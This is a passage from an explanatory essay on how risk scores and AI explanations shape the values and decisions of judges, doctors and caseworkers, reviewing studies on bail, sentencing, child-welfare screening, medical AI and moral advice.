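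Green and Chen answer another possible objection, that the score influenced the people estimating risk more than the people making decisions, and their reply partly applies here. They point out that almost half of the applicants whose perceived risk fell faced more refusals, and they find it implausible that the same score lowered one group's risk estimates and raised the other's. But if people had merely relabeled their impressions, nobody's estimates would have had to rise. Refusals would have risen by chance for about half of these applicants and fallen for the rest, and they did fall for 52%.

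The survey of priorities can't show whether the score changed how people weighed their priorities, because people whose values and weighing both stayed the same would also have reported no change. Researchers could get a clearer answer by telling everyone at the start how often such loans fail, and by asking the people who made decisions for their own risk estimates after the last case. The loan experiment shows that better predictions don't automatically produce the decisions policy makers expect, but it is weaker evidence that the score changed what people cared about. The hotel experiment is better evidence of that change, because both groups had essentially the same facts.

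### When poverty stops being an excuse

Green and Chen cite a sentencing experiment whose participants, unlike their own, were judges. In *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (2020), Skeem, Scurich and Monahan gave each of 340 judges one of four versions of a drug case and asked for a sentence of probation, jail or prison. The defendant was either a casual construction laborer who had dropped out of high school or a computer technician with a degree. Half the versions included a risk assessment, which was the same for both men.

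Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* quotes the figures. Without the risk assessment, the chance of incarceration was 45.8% for the poor man and 59.5% for the affluent one. With it, the chances were 61.2% and 44.4%. If the groups were the same size, the overall rate was about 53% with or without the assessment, so averages alone would have shown no effect.

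Skeem and colleagues suggest that poverty may make a man seem less to blame for a past crime but more likely to commit another. Judges who were thinking mainly about blame treated it as a reason for mercy. The risk assessment may have directed their attention to future crime, where the same poverty counted against him. A hidden age factor can similarly turn youth from an excuse into a reason for punishment, but here the judges could read about the man's circumstances for themselves, so explaining the score would not have prevented the reversal.

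In a survey that Skeem and colleagues cite, eight in ten judges said that both blame and risk should affect a sentence. A judge with that view could defend treating poverty as a reason for leniency or as a reason for prison. It is harder to see how she could defend switching from the first to the second once she sees a risk assessment.

But the sentences alone can't rule out a factual mistake. Skeem and colleagues suggest that stereotypes may have led judges to read the same score as a sign of greater danger in a poor man. They also deliberately chose a borderline case and expect a smaller effect in real courtrooms, where judges have much more information and meet the defendant.

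### Values built into the target and the cut-off

The changes in values described so far occur in the person reading the score. The software's builders also make value judgments when they choose what to predict and where to set cutoffs. A judge or doctor can then adopt those judgments without recognizing them as value judgments.

Green and Chen's bail score shows how this happens with a target. Like many real tools, it predicts whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. In the records they used, 29.8% of released defendants had at least one of these outcomes, and 15.0% were arrested again. About half of those counted as failures had therefore only missed a court date. A judge may think that a new crime is far worse than a missed hearing, but the score gives both the same weight.

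A cut-off can have the same effect in medicine. Software might mark a scan as suspicious when the chance of cancer is above 5%. By the threshold formula, that cut-off treats a missed cancer as 19 times as bad as a needless biopsy. A patient who dreads the procedure may think a missed cancer is only nine times as bad, which puts her own threshold at 10%. If her risk is 7%, the software flags her scan even though her values favor waiting. A doctor who sees only the word "suspicious" may take it for a medical finding and order the biopsy.

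Birch, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values*, object to built-in cut-offs because patients differ in how they feel about the two kinds of mistake, so doctors have to find out what each patient thinks. Showing the doctor the 7% would make this easier, but she could then focus more on the cancer risk because it has a number and dread doesn't.

Treatment rankings involve a similar choice. IBM's Watson for Oncology sorted cancer treatments into recommended, possible and not recommended, and ranked them by how long patients lived without the disease returning. McDougall argues in *Computer knows best?* that such a ranking treats living as long as possible as everyone's goal. If one treatment gives a patient 24 months of life, most of them spent feeling ill, and another gives 18 months in fairly good health, the software ranks the first one higher.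 A patient who thinks a month of illness is worth half a month of health would count the 24 months as about 12, and prefer the second treatment.

Her doctor might choose the 24 months for himself. But if he believes a patient's priorities should decide the treatment, and he recommends the top-ranked one without asking about hers, he has departed from his own values. He may not notice, because the ranking matches his own preference.

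McDougall considers the reply that doctor and patient can still discuss the list. She answers that the patient's values should shape the ranking from the start, rather than come in only after the list is finished. The hotel experiment gives her worry some support. Chicago Booth's *To Sway Someone's Decision, Use Numbers* applies that research to terminal cancer, where life expectancy is easy to put into numbers and quality of life is not. It suggests that doctors should emphasize the size of whatever lacks a number. McDougall thinks software could also help if it asked patients about their goals before ranking anything.

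Builders of newer medical AI make these choices partly through training, when people reward some answers over others. In Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025), Isaac Kohane argues that this stage determines whether a system favors the priorities of doctors, hospital administrators or insurers. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* describes a proposed label that would show how a model handles test cases involving value judgments. The label might show that the model's answers usually match those of insurers and often differ from those of patients. It would alert a doctor to the model's leaning, but she would still have to ask what her patient wants.

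### Passing attention and lasting change

Someone who picks a hotel because its rating is a number may choose differently tomorrow if the page looks different. Nguyen worries about a more lasting change, which he calls value capture. A person has values that are rich, subtle or still forming, and an institution or technology offers her a simpler version of them, usually a number. Then "the simplified version takes over", as Nguyen puts it in a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026).

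Using a number does not have to lead to value capture. Someone who wants to feel healthier can aim for a daily step count, check after a few months whether she does feel healthier, and drop the target if she doesn't. She is still judging the target by her own idea of health. If she keeps chasing steps even though her knees hurt, value capture has happened.

Nguyen also describes a partial form, "application capture", in which people still describe their values as before but use the number whenever they apply them. An academic may sincerely say that she cares about truth, yet judge each of her articles by its citation count. A judge could likewise say that she balances liberty against safety but in practice ask only whether the score is high, and a survey of her priorities would not reveal this.

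Nguyen's main evidence of capture is a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before *U.S. News & World Report* began ranking the schools, applicants often read about each school's mission, visited, and thought about what kind of lawyer they wanted to become. Afterward, in the online discussions they studied, most applicants focused on getting into the highest-ranked school they could. Some had practical reasons, since employers also look at rankings, but Nguyen reports that a majority seemed to care about rank itself. Schools that had served poor local communities also changed their practices, though he accepts that they may only have been protecting their income.

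This is some evidence of lasting change, but it is hard to apply to decision aids. Many applicants had not yet worked out what they wanted, whereas a judge may have held her views for decades. A ranking is also meant to measure how good a school is overall, while a risk score measures one consideration among several. And online discussions can't show how any one person's values changed over time.

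Nguyen's other example suggests that warnings about a score's limits may not be enough. The United Nations publishes an index that ranks countries by quality of life, and issued it with a long report on how much the ranking oversimplified. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, governments mostly ignored the report and competed to move up the ranking, even though a higher rank brought no concrete reward.

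The evidence for a passing shift is better, because Chang and colleagues changed the format at random and found that choices moved while stated priorities did not. Green and Chen's survey also fits a passing shift if the change in weighing was real. But both studies observed people only briefly, and application capture would also leave stated priorities unchanged. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to let people use a score for months, then remove it from some of their cases at random. If the score had only drawn their attention, their decisions should return to the old pattern at once. If it had changed their habits, they would keep looking for signs of risk and giving them the same extra weight. In the Texas county that Sloan and colleagues studied, the early effects on release disappeared within two months while the policy remained in place, which is some evidence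 against a habit that grows with use. But release rates alone can't rule out such a habit, since the same number of releases could go to different people.

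## The view that unaided judgment strays further, and what overrides show

Some people doubt the assumption behind the explanations so far, that a judge acts on her values until software interferes. Working alone, she might release a man on Monday and jail someone just like him on Thursday because she slept badly, though nothing in her values justifies treating them differently. An aid that treated the two men alike could bring her decisions closer to her values, even if its rule were cruder than her best judgment.

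The economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan write that the same judge treats cases differently from day to day, which behavioral scientists call noise. In an invented example, the judge's threshold for detention, on reflection, is 25%. On a third of her days she is harsh and acts as if it were 15%, on another third she is lenient and acts as if it were 35%, and on the rest she uses 25%. If defendants' risks are spread evenly from 15% to 35%, a third of her decisions about them go against her own values.

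Suppose she instead followed an aid with a fixed cutoff of 20%, which is lower than her own cutoff of 25%. She would make the wrong decision only for defendants between 20% and 25%, who make up a quarter of the group. With a cutoff of 15%, she would make the wrong decision for half the group. The argument therefore holds only if the values built into the aid are reasonably close to hers.

Some of this noise does little harm by the judge's own values. Suppose she considers a harmful release three times as bad as a needless detention. For a defendant with a 24% risk, the expected loss is 0.72 if she releases him and 0.76 if she jails him, so a bad mood that leads her to jail him does almost no harm by her values. At a 16% risk, the losses are 0.48 and 0.84, and the mood matters a good deal. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law*, which draws on half a million asylum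 decisions, links the influence of irrelevant factors to judges with only weak preferences about the relevant ones. Noise of that kind may not take a judge far from her values, but it matters just as much to the person she jails.

### Formulas fitted to an expert's judgments

In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg published a test of whether a formula that imitated an expert could be more accurate than the expert. Twenty-nine clinicians had judged from personality-test scores whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, Goldberg worked out the weights on the test scores that best reproduced the clinician's judgments, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. The formulas still matched the diagnoses slightly better than the clinicians did, with an average correlation of 0.31 against 0.28. Robyn Dawes reported a similar result in 1971 for a committee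 that admitted graduate students. A formula fitted to the committee's own ratings predicted what professors later thought of the students better than the ratings did.

A copy of a person's judgment can do better than the person. Suppose a caseworker rates how urgently families need a visit. She scores present danger and past reports from 0 to 5 each, and on reflection, she thinks present danger should count twice as much. Her ratings also vary with her mood.

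| Present danger | Past reports | Her ratings of four such families | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 6, 9, 10, 7 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 8, 12, 11, 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 7, 10, 11, 8 | 9 |

One more point of danger raises her average rating by 2, and one more past report raises it by 1. The formula that fits her ratings is (2 × danger) + reports, which is what she believes. Her moods had nothing to do with the families, so their effects canceled out in the averages. On her own, she gave a 10 to a family with a danger of 3 and an 8 to a family with a danger of 4 and the same number of reports, so the family in less danger got the earlier visit. The formula would have put the family in more danger first.

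Goldberg and Dawes were testing predictions, so applying their findings to values needs some care. Dawes later found that formulas with random weights predicted about as well as those fitted to experts' judgments, as long as each weight had the right sign. This means that consistency accounts for most of a formula's predictive accuracy. But the caseworker also cares about the weights themselves, and would not accept a formula that counted past reports twice as much as danger, however consistently it did so.

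Averaging also removes only the errors that vary. If she is harsh every day because she is afraid of the newspapers, the formula will be harsh too. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about software that copies a radiologist. The software predicts the diagnosis the radiologist would give in the moment, while its builders hope for the one they would give on reflection. And a formula with two inputs cannot account for something that comes up once a year, such as a parent who has just gone into the hospital.

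### Simulating bail decisions in New York City

The best-known modern evidence for this view comes from bail decisions. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm on court records from New York City and simulated the results of letting it decide whom to jail. In one simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed. In another, the number jailed fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

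The records used in these simulations are incomplete, because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them. To address this, Kleinberg and colleagues relied partly on the court's near-random assignment of cases to judges. Strict and lenient judges therefore see similar defendants, and the extra people a strict judge jails resemble people a lenient judge has released, whose later behavior is on record.

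Kleinberg and colleagues also repeated Goldberg's exercise. They built a model that predicted the judges' own decisions, and found that following it would have led to better results than the judges achieved. The judges apparently lost more through inconsistency than they gained from seeing things in court that were not in the files. They may have reacted to a defendant's appearance, for example, or to their own mood.

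But a simulation like this counts only what its designers chose to measure. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that judges may care about more than the outcome the algorithm predicts, and especially about violent crime or racial inequality. In their simulations, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

Those checks make it unlikely that the judges were sacrificing accuracy to prevent violence or promote racial equality. They do less to rule out goals that the data don't capture. Suppose a judge releases a woman with a 35% risk because she is the only adult at home with two children. If an algorithm jails her and releases a childless man with a 30% risk, that counts as an improvement in the simulation, even though the judge might think it deeply wrong.

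### Most overriding judges did worse than the algorithm

New York's judges made their decisions without seeing Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm. When judges do see a recommendation, researchers can study their overrides to learn what the judges' own judgment adds. Overrides keep decisions in line with people's own values if people use them mainly to act on values the software leaves out. But if people override mainly because they misread the risk, taking away that power might serve their values better.

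*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges saw two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The algorithm recommended detention if the new-arrest score was 6 and release if it was lower. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

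Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, because counting harmful releases alone would make every lenient judge look bad. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been rearrested if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who agrees with the algorithm about who is riskier, and just wants to release more people, gets the same result as the algorithm. A judge who does worse has released riskier people than necessary and jailed safer ones in their place.

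About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Among the people they released, the share who missed court or were rearrested was on average 2.4 percentage points higher, an increase of 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. Of the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% missed court or were rearrested, while Angelova and colleagues estimate that the figure would have been 14.7% if the court had released everyone. That estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, so the difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that judges were keeping the more dangerous people in jail. Angelova and colleagues repeat the 90% finding in the 2025 journal version.

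The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. The estimates for individual judges are rough, so Angelova and colleagues compared judges who had probably done well with those who had probably done badly. The two groups overrode the software about equally often and for defendants with similar scores. They did not differ detectably in experience, sex, race or politics, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

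The groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither fact predicts much. They were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, which does predict trouble. They also set money bail about 10 percentage points more often, while the stronger judges more often ordered supervision or conditions about drugs and alcohol. In a survey about setting money bail, the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The stronger judges gave more weight to mental health, addiction and whether the defendant had any money.

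Angelova and colleagues also compared the judges with formulas fitted to the judges' own decisions. The weaker judges, like Goldberg's clinicians, did worse than their formulas, while the stronger judges did better than theirs. A fitted formula therefore helps someone whose departures from her usual pattern are mostly noise, and harms someone whose departures have good reasons.

One result comes close to showing the inconsistent judge from the opening example. After an unrelated defendant was arrested for a violent crime, the weaker judges became harsher, while the stronger judges did not change. The weaker judges' release rates were 5.6 percentage points lower over their next four shifts and were back to normal by the fourth. Whatever caused the change, few of them would defend jailing one person because of what another had done.

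### Whether those judges had other goals

A judge who does worse than the algorithm at preventing missed court dates and arrests may have been pursuing another goal. The law in this city allows judges to consider only the risk of a missed court date or a new arrest, but they may have other goals anyway, so Angelova and colleagues looked for them.

They scored the judges again on missed court dates alone, on arrests alone and on violent arrests alone, and got similar results. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. About a third of the judges had smaller racial disparities than the algorithm, and these tended to be the more accurate judges, which suggests that judges weren't giving up accuracy to treat white and nonwhite defendants more equally.

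Angelova and colleagues also compared judges with the algorithm within groups, such as younger and older defendants. A judge who is lenient toward the young out of mercy will release more of them, but she should still release the safer ones first, and so do as well as the algorithm would at the same release rate. At least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm within every group they examined by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge. Mercy toward the young may explain some of the overrides, but it can't explain why these judges did worse than the algorithm when choosing which young defendants to release.

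A judge could still have had a reason that the data don't record, such as a sick parent at home who depends on the defendant. The city's procedure makes such reasons less likely to explain much, because judges would rarely have learned of them. Judges generally decided before the hearing, from a written report that listed the defendant's charges and telephone number. The hearing took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes, and judges seldom asked the defendant any questions.

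For this city, the evidence favors mistakes, and most of them look like factual errors rather than divergence. This supports the view that judges' own judgment leads them away from the results they want. There is less support for the stronger claim that they apply their values inconsistently, because the evidence for it is mainly their reaction to an unrelated crime. All 62 judges had the scores, so the study can't show how far they would have strayed without them.

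### Young defendants in Virginia

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from sentencing, where the law allows judges to pursue several goals at once. From July 2002, Virginia's courts gave risk scores to people with no record of violence who were convicted of drug, theft or fraud felonies, if the state's guidelines called for jail or prison. A low score came with a recommendation for a lighter punishment, such as probation instead of jail. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that this recommendation led to lighter sentences. Defendants just inside the low-risk range were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just outside it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

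Yet judges gave the lighter punishment in only 44% of the cases where the form recommended it. "I also don't go to psychics," one judge told other researchers about risk scores.

Among defendants with the same score and the same recommended sentence under the guidelines, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to give the lighter punishment to those under 23, whether or not the form recommended it. They were also more lenient toward women and the unemployed. The score counts youth only as a sign of risk, and Stevenson and Doleac think judges were also treating it as a reason for mercy.

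Stevenson and Doleac then estimated how much of this leniency remained after the score was introduced. They compared young defendants with older ones, before and after July 2002, and used defendants ineligible for scoring to account for other changes over the same years. Young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and their sentences grew about 12% longer. To estimate what would have happened under full compliance, they replaced the real sentences with simulated ones in which everyone in the low-risk range stayed out of jail and everyone else got a sentence based only on the score and the guidelines. In that simulation, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, and their sentences grew by roughly half.

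Judges avoided 11 of those 15 points by departing from the recommendations. If they valued leniency toward the young, they preserved most of it.

The remaining 4 points are harder to interpret. The score may have led judges to count youth against people they would otherwise have spared, which would be divergence. Or judges may have learned from it that some young defendants were riskier than they had thought, and adjusted in line with their own values. The form gave only a ranking, with no percentage chance of reoffending, so judges could not have learned much about how large the risk was.

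These estimates come from the 2019 working paper. The abstract of the journal version (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) gives no figures but reaches the same conclusion, that judges departed from the recommendations in ways "suggestive of alternative objectives". According to the abstract, strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but led to longer sentences for young people.

Stevenson and Doleac also looked for signs that judges were correcting the tool's predictions. They built a second risk score from a longer list of facts about each defendant's record. If judges had been spotting dangers that the official score missed, their departures from it should have tracked the second score, but they did not. New felony convictions also did not fall after the tool was introduced. This suggests that judges were not departing from the score because they predicted better. They may have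 done so out of mercy or because they predicted poorly.

Among defendants outside the low-risk range, judges were also about 3 percentage points less likely to give a lighter punishment to Black defendants than to white defendants with similar scores. The freedom that let judges protect a value they held may also have let them act on a racial preference that some of them would disown.

Attributing these sentences to judges alone is also a simplification. Most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and prosecutors often negotiate the sentence, which the judge then approves. Some of the leniency toward young defendants may reflect prosecutors' values, or their guesses about what a judge would accept.

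Stevenson and Doleac argue that if judges everywhere dislike jailing the young, who are also the most likely to reoffend, then bail simulations such as that of Kleinberg and colleagues count some deliberate mercy as bad prediction and overstate the gains from using an algorithm. Angelova and colleagues partly answer this by comparing defendants of similar ages, among whom judges still did badly. But their evidence comes from another city, and from a stage of the process at which the law does not allow mercy as a reason.

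*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in courtrooms, finds that decision aids have had modest or no effects on bail and sentencing decisions. But an average can hide changes. In Virginia, the overall incarceration rate for people covered by the tool stayed the same, while sentences became longer for those with high scores and shorter for those with low scores.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

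A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers measure how often people override a score when it is wrong. After the county introduced its child welfare screening tool in August 2016, some database queries returned zeros instead of the real figures, so the tool sometimes displayed a score that was too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores call screeners had seen and the decisions they had made.

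The screeners' decisions followed the correct scores more closely than the scores they were shown. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, screeners sent about 30% of cases for investigation if that score was right or too high, and nearly 60% if it was too low. They had never seen the correct score, so they must have picked up the danger from the call or the family's records. Investigators who visited the families tended to agree with them. More than half of the cases that were scored too low and sent on led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

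Screeners were less good at catching scores that were too high. In most of the range, they investigated overscored cases about as often as correctly scored ones. At the top, where closing a case required a supervisor's approval, they investigated 57% of the cases marked for mandatory investigation by mistake, compared with 66% of all cases marked that way. Someone who fears missing an abused child will naturally be quicker to correct a low score than a high one.

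De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest why these screeners did better than critics of human judgment would expect. The screeners could check the records the software used and see the real numbers, whereas the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city had little more than a written report. The screeners had also learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read a file without a score. Someone hired a year later might not have that skill, and the study can't show how such a person would do.

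All this evidence concerns whether screeners get the facts right. A screener who notices a family's history of abuse that the software missed has corrected a prediction. She applies her values when the score is right and she still decides against investigating, perhaps because somebody visited the family last month or because the allegation is trivial. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a screener should consider more than the risk the tool measures, so she can trust the score completely and still not follow it. Their data can't show how many of the cases were closed for reasons like these.

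### One pattern of overrides, two explanations

Suppose a judge sees 200 defendants. Half are 19 years old and have a 40% risk of doing harm if released, and half are 40 years old and have a 30% risk. The software recommends detention for all of them. She overrides it for every 19-year-old and follows it for every 40-year-old. Of the 100 people she releases, 40 do harm. If she had released the 40-year-olds instead, 30 would have, so at her own release rate she does 10 percentage points worse than the software.

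She may underestimate the risk of young defendants. If she thinks it is 20%, she will release them because her usual threshold for detention is 25%. Or she may know that their risk is 40% and believe that jailing a harmless teenager is three times as bad as jailing a harmless adult. She would then consider needlessly detaining a 19-year-old as bad as a harmful release, which she also considers three times as bad as jailing a harmless adult, so her threshold for teenagers would be 50%.

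| | She misjudges the risk | She wants to spare the young |
|---|---|---|
| Her estimate of a 19-year-old's risk | 20% | 40% |
| Her threshold for a 19-year-old | 25% | 50% |
| 19-year-olds released | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful releases | 40 | 40 |
| Loss from releasing them, by her values | 40 × 3 = 120 | 40 × 3 = 120 |
| Loss from jailing them, by her values | 60 × 1 = 60 | 60 × 3 = 180 |

The court's records would be identical whether she has misjudged the risk or wants to spare the young. If she has misjudged the risk, her overrides have doubled the loss by her own values, from 60 to 120, and forcing her to follow the software would help her. If she wants to spare the young, her overrides have cut that loss by a third, from 180 to 120, and forcing her to follow the software would work against what she wants.

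Comparing defendants of the same age, as Angelova and colleagues did, can reveal a judge who chooses badly within an age group, but it can't distinguish a mistaken belief about a whole group from a wish to spare it. The judge in this example treats all the 19-year-olds alike, so among them she does no worse than the software, whichever explanation is true.

The judge's own estimates of the risk would show which explanation is right. If she writes down 20% for the 19-year-olds, she has misjudged them, and if she writes down 40%, she has chosen to take the risk. Neither the mid-Atlantic study nor the Virginia one had such estimates, so Stevenson and Doleac have to argue from the long legal tradition of leniency toward the young. To avoid drawing her attention to risk, researchers could ask for the estimates after she decides, or only in a random share of cases.

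They could also correct her beliefs and see whether her decisions change. A court could show half of its judges, chosen at random, how often 19-year-olds with a given score had actually reoffended. Judges who had underestimated the risk would likely start to jail more of them, while judges acting out of mercy would likely carry on as before.

Neither test would detect a judge who spares one teenager and jails the next for no reason. Researchers would have to give her the same file twice without telling her, some weeks apart and with the name changed. If her decisions differed, they could show her both files together and ask which decision she stands by.

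## Whether seeing the model's reasoning keeps decisions in line with values

A housing officer usually offers urgent accommodation to families that her software scores at 60 or more. One family scores 55. The software added 40 points for overcrowding and 25 for a child's asthma, then took off 10 because the parents had missed appointments. The officer thinks missed appointments shouldn't affect who gets a home. She turns the family away if she sees only the total, but if she also sees the breakdown, she can ignore the deduction, get to 65 and offer them a place.

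Showing a decision-maker the model's reasons could take her further from her values if reasons mainly persuade. People who blame opacity expect her to go back to weighing the case in her own way once she can see how the score came about. But suppose the software gives a written explanation that the home is crowded and a child is ill, but the missed appointments raise doubts about whether the family would keep up a tenancy. This covers the same three facts and adds a reason to count the appointments. She may turn the family away and feel surer about it than before.

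She might also decide, on reflection, that missed appointments do matter. In that case her values have changed, and her decision still follows them. It is therefore not enough for an experiment to show that an explanation changed a decision.

### Explanations of wrong advice

Most experiments on explanations test whether they help people reject a wrong answer. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies of overreliance on AI with 19,774 participants. They conclude that explanations often make software more acceptable without making decisions more accurate, and that some explanations increase reliance on wrong advice.

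In one study, 92 radiologists read mammograms, some of them with heat maps showing which parts of the image had influenced the software. The heat maps improved accuracy only when the software was right. When it was wrong, they tended to encourage overdiagnosis, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. Overall, though, the groups did not differ significantly. In a study of 220 psychiatrists choosing antidepressants, explanations with little information were the most misleading when the software was wrong. In a hiring experiment with 1,403 people, complex explanations took so much mental effort that people struggled to use them.

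Software can also explain a recommendation by showing similar past cases. Romeo and Conti cite a study in which 41 people screened chemotherapy prescriptions with several kinds of explanation, including this one. None significantly helped them spot wrong recommendations, although such a small study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Similar cases also have a drawback where values are concerned, because they show what somebody decided in the past. If the housing office has always turned away families who miss appointments, the officer will see a series of refusals that make the old policy seem reasonable.

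One study in the review found otherwise. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave 731 people AI help with mazes, and explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to use. Anyone can check a line drawn through a maze by seeing whether it crosses a wall, but there is no such check for a value judgment.

Romeo and Conti's studies mostly count how often people agree with incorrect recommendations, which makes them better evidence about factual errors than about divergence.

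An experiment with hospital staff has the same limitation, but it shows how little an explanation can protect people from a biased model. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how Jabbour, Sjoding, Wiens and colleagues asked 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing to fail. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. A sound model raised this to 75.9%, or 77.4% if they also saw an explanation based on the patient's chest X-ray. For other patients, the researchers used a systematically biased model, and accuracy fell to 61.7% without an explanation and 63.9% with one.

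That last difference could be due to chance. The plausible effect ranges from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the explanations may have undone more than half of the damage or none of it. A highlighted patch of lung shows which part of the image influenced the diagnosis but not why, and it looks much the same whether the diagnosis is right or wrong.

Heat maps also added little for 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans, according to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of such tools. The software's predictions raised the surgeons' accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

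A counterfactual explanation shows what would have changed the output, such as "with no missed appointments, the score would be 65". In another experiment from the same review, 118 people without medical training understood counterfactuals better than maps of important factors. They also trusted them more, which is useful only if the software is trustworthy. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactuals and found that men understood the model less well than women and relied on it less. The experiment was not designed to compare men and women, but it gives some reason to doubt that people who understand a model better will rely on it less.

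### Explanations that point out a bias

Explanations may help more when they reveal a problem the decision-maker already cares about. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested explanations that highlighted racial bias in AI parole recommendations. The explanations made people's decisions fairer but did not significantly reduce automation bias.

Someone who believes in treating races equally can act on such a warning without adopting anyone else's views about crime. But fairness has more than one definition. One requires that prisoners who would not reoffend have the same chance of parole whatever their race. Another requires that people who get parole reoffend at the same rate whatever their race. If reoffending rates differ between groups, software generally can't satisfy both. A warning based on the first definition could lead someone who believes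 in the second to reject a recommendation she would otherwise have endorsed. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* cautions designers that the definition they choose is likely to affect what people do, and calls for research into cases where the chosen definition conflicts with people's own idea of fairness.

A list of factors can also conceal a bias. If software marks applicants down for gaps in employment, gender won't appear on the list, even though women may have more gaps. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) distinguishes such "proxy" features from "protected" ones such as gender. An employer who wants to avoid putting women at a disadvantage has to know that employment gaps are linked to gender, as well as that the software counts them.

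### What readers miss in written reasoning

Language models can give their reasons in prose, which can cover almost anything a person might want to consider, but the reader has to notice what is missing. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture and description of a social situation, a model's verdict on whether the behavior was acceptable, and step-by-step reasoning for that verdict. Some people saw sound reasoning. For others, the researchers had removed an important step, inserted a contradiction or made up a detail. They asked everyone whether the reasoning contained an error, and then how much they agreed with the verdict.

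| Reasoning shown | Readers who reported an error | Average agreement with the verdict (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 |
| Important step missing | 39.4% | 4.00 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 |
| Made-up detail | 66.3% | 3.38 |

Since 15.5% of readers reported an error in sound reasoning, some of the 39.4% were probably guessing. A missing step also barely reduced agreement. Unlike these readers, a caseworker would not have a direct question to prompt her, but she would know more about the case.

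Omissions are the most worrying of these flaws for someone trying to follow her own values, and they were also the most common flaw Park and colleagues found in the ordinary reasoning of six models. Confident wording, such as "it is evident that", cut the odds that a reader would report an error by about 40% compared with neutral wording, while agreement and trust stayed the same.

People who agreed with the verdict also reported fewer errors. Park and colleagues suggest that agreement makes people less critical. But people may have disagreed because they spotted an error, especially since the question about errors came first.

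*Is That Clear?* (2026) summarizes similar findings by Kim and colleagues. Explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, while links to sources helped them reject wrong answers. Both could make people less willing to ask follow-up questions, and the ability to ask them is one of a chatbot's main advantages over a printed score.

Developers can also make an explanation more persuasive without changing the prediction it supports. For *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), researchers had a language model write neutral, somewhat persuasive and extremely persuasive explanations. Their analysis of the texts confirmed that the versions differed. The extremely persuasive ones contained exaggerated and manipulative language.

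### Moral advice with and without reasons

Experiments on moral advice come closer to testing values, because the facts alone don't settle the answer. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, put 18 dilemmas to 165 people, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. Some answered alone. Others joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same scripted answers, and answered after four of the actors had spoken. The rest heard a robotic voice they believed was an AI system. It gave some of them only an answer, and gave others a sentence or two of justification as well, such as an appeal to minimizing harm. On 12 of the dilemmas, the scripted answers went against the ones people usually give.

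Venerina and colleagues scored conformity on a scale where lower numbers mean more conformity. The video-call group averaged 1.12, people who heard the AI's reasons 1.23, and people who heard only its answers 1.56. The difference between the first two could be due to chance, but both groups conformed significantly more than the third. AI advice with reasons therefore influenced people about as much as a unanimous group did, and advice without reasons influenced them less. These scores only allow comparisons between the groups, so they don't show how far anyone moved from the answer they would have given alone.

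Participants also wrote their answers down privately. In the video-call group, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% among people who heard the AI's reasons. The crowd had often changed only what people said aloud. Venerina and colleagues conclude that the AI's reasons changed people's minds. That may be right, but people wrote their answers just after saying them, and some may have repeated what they said in order to be consistent.

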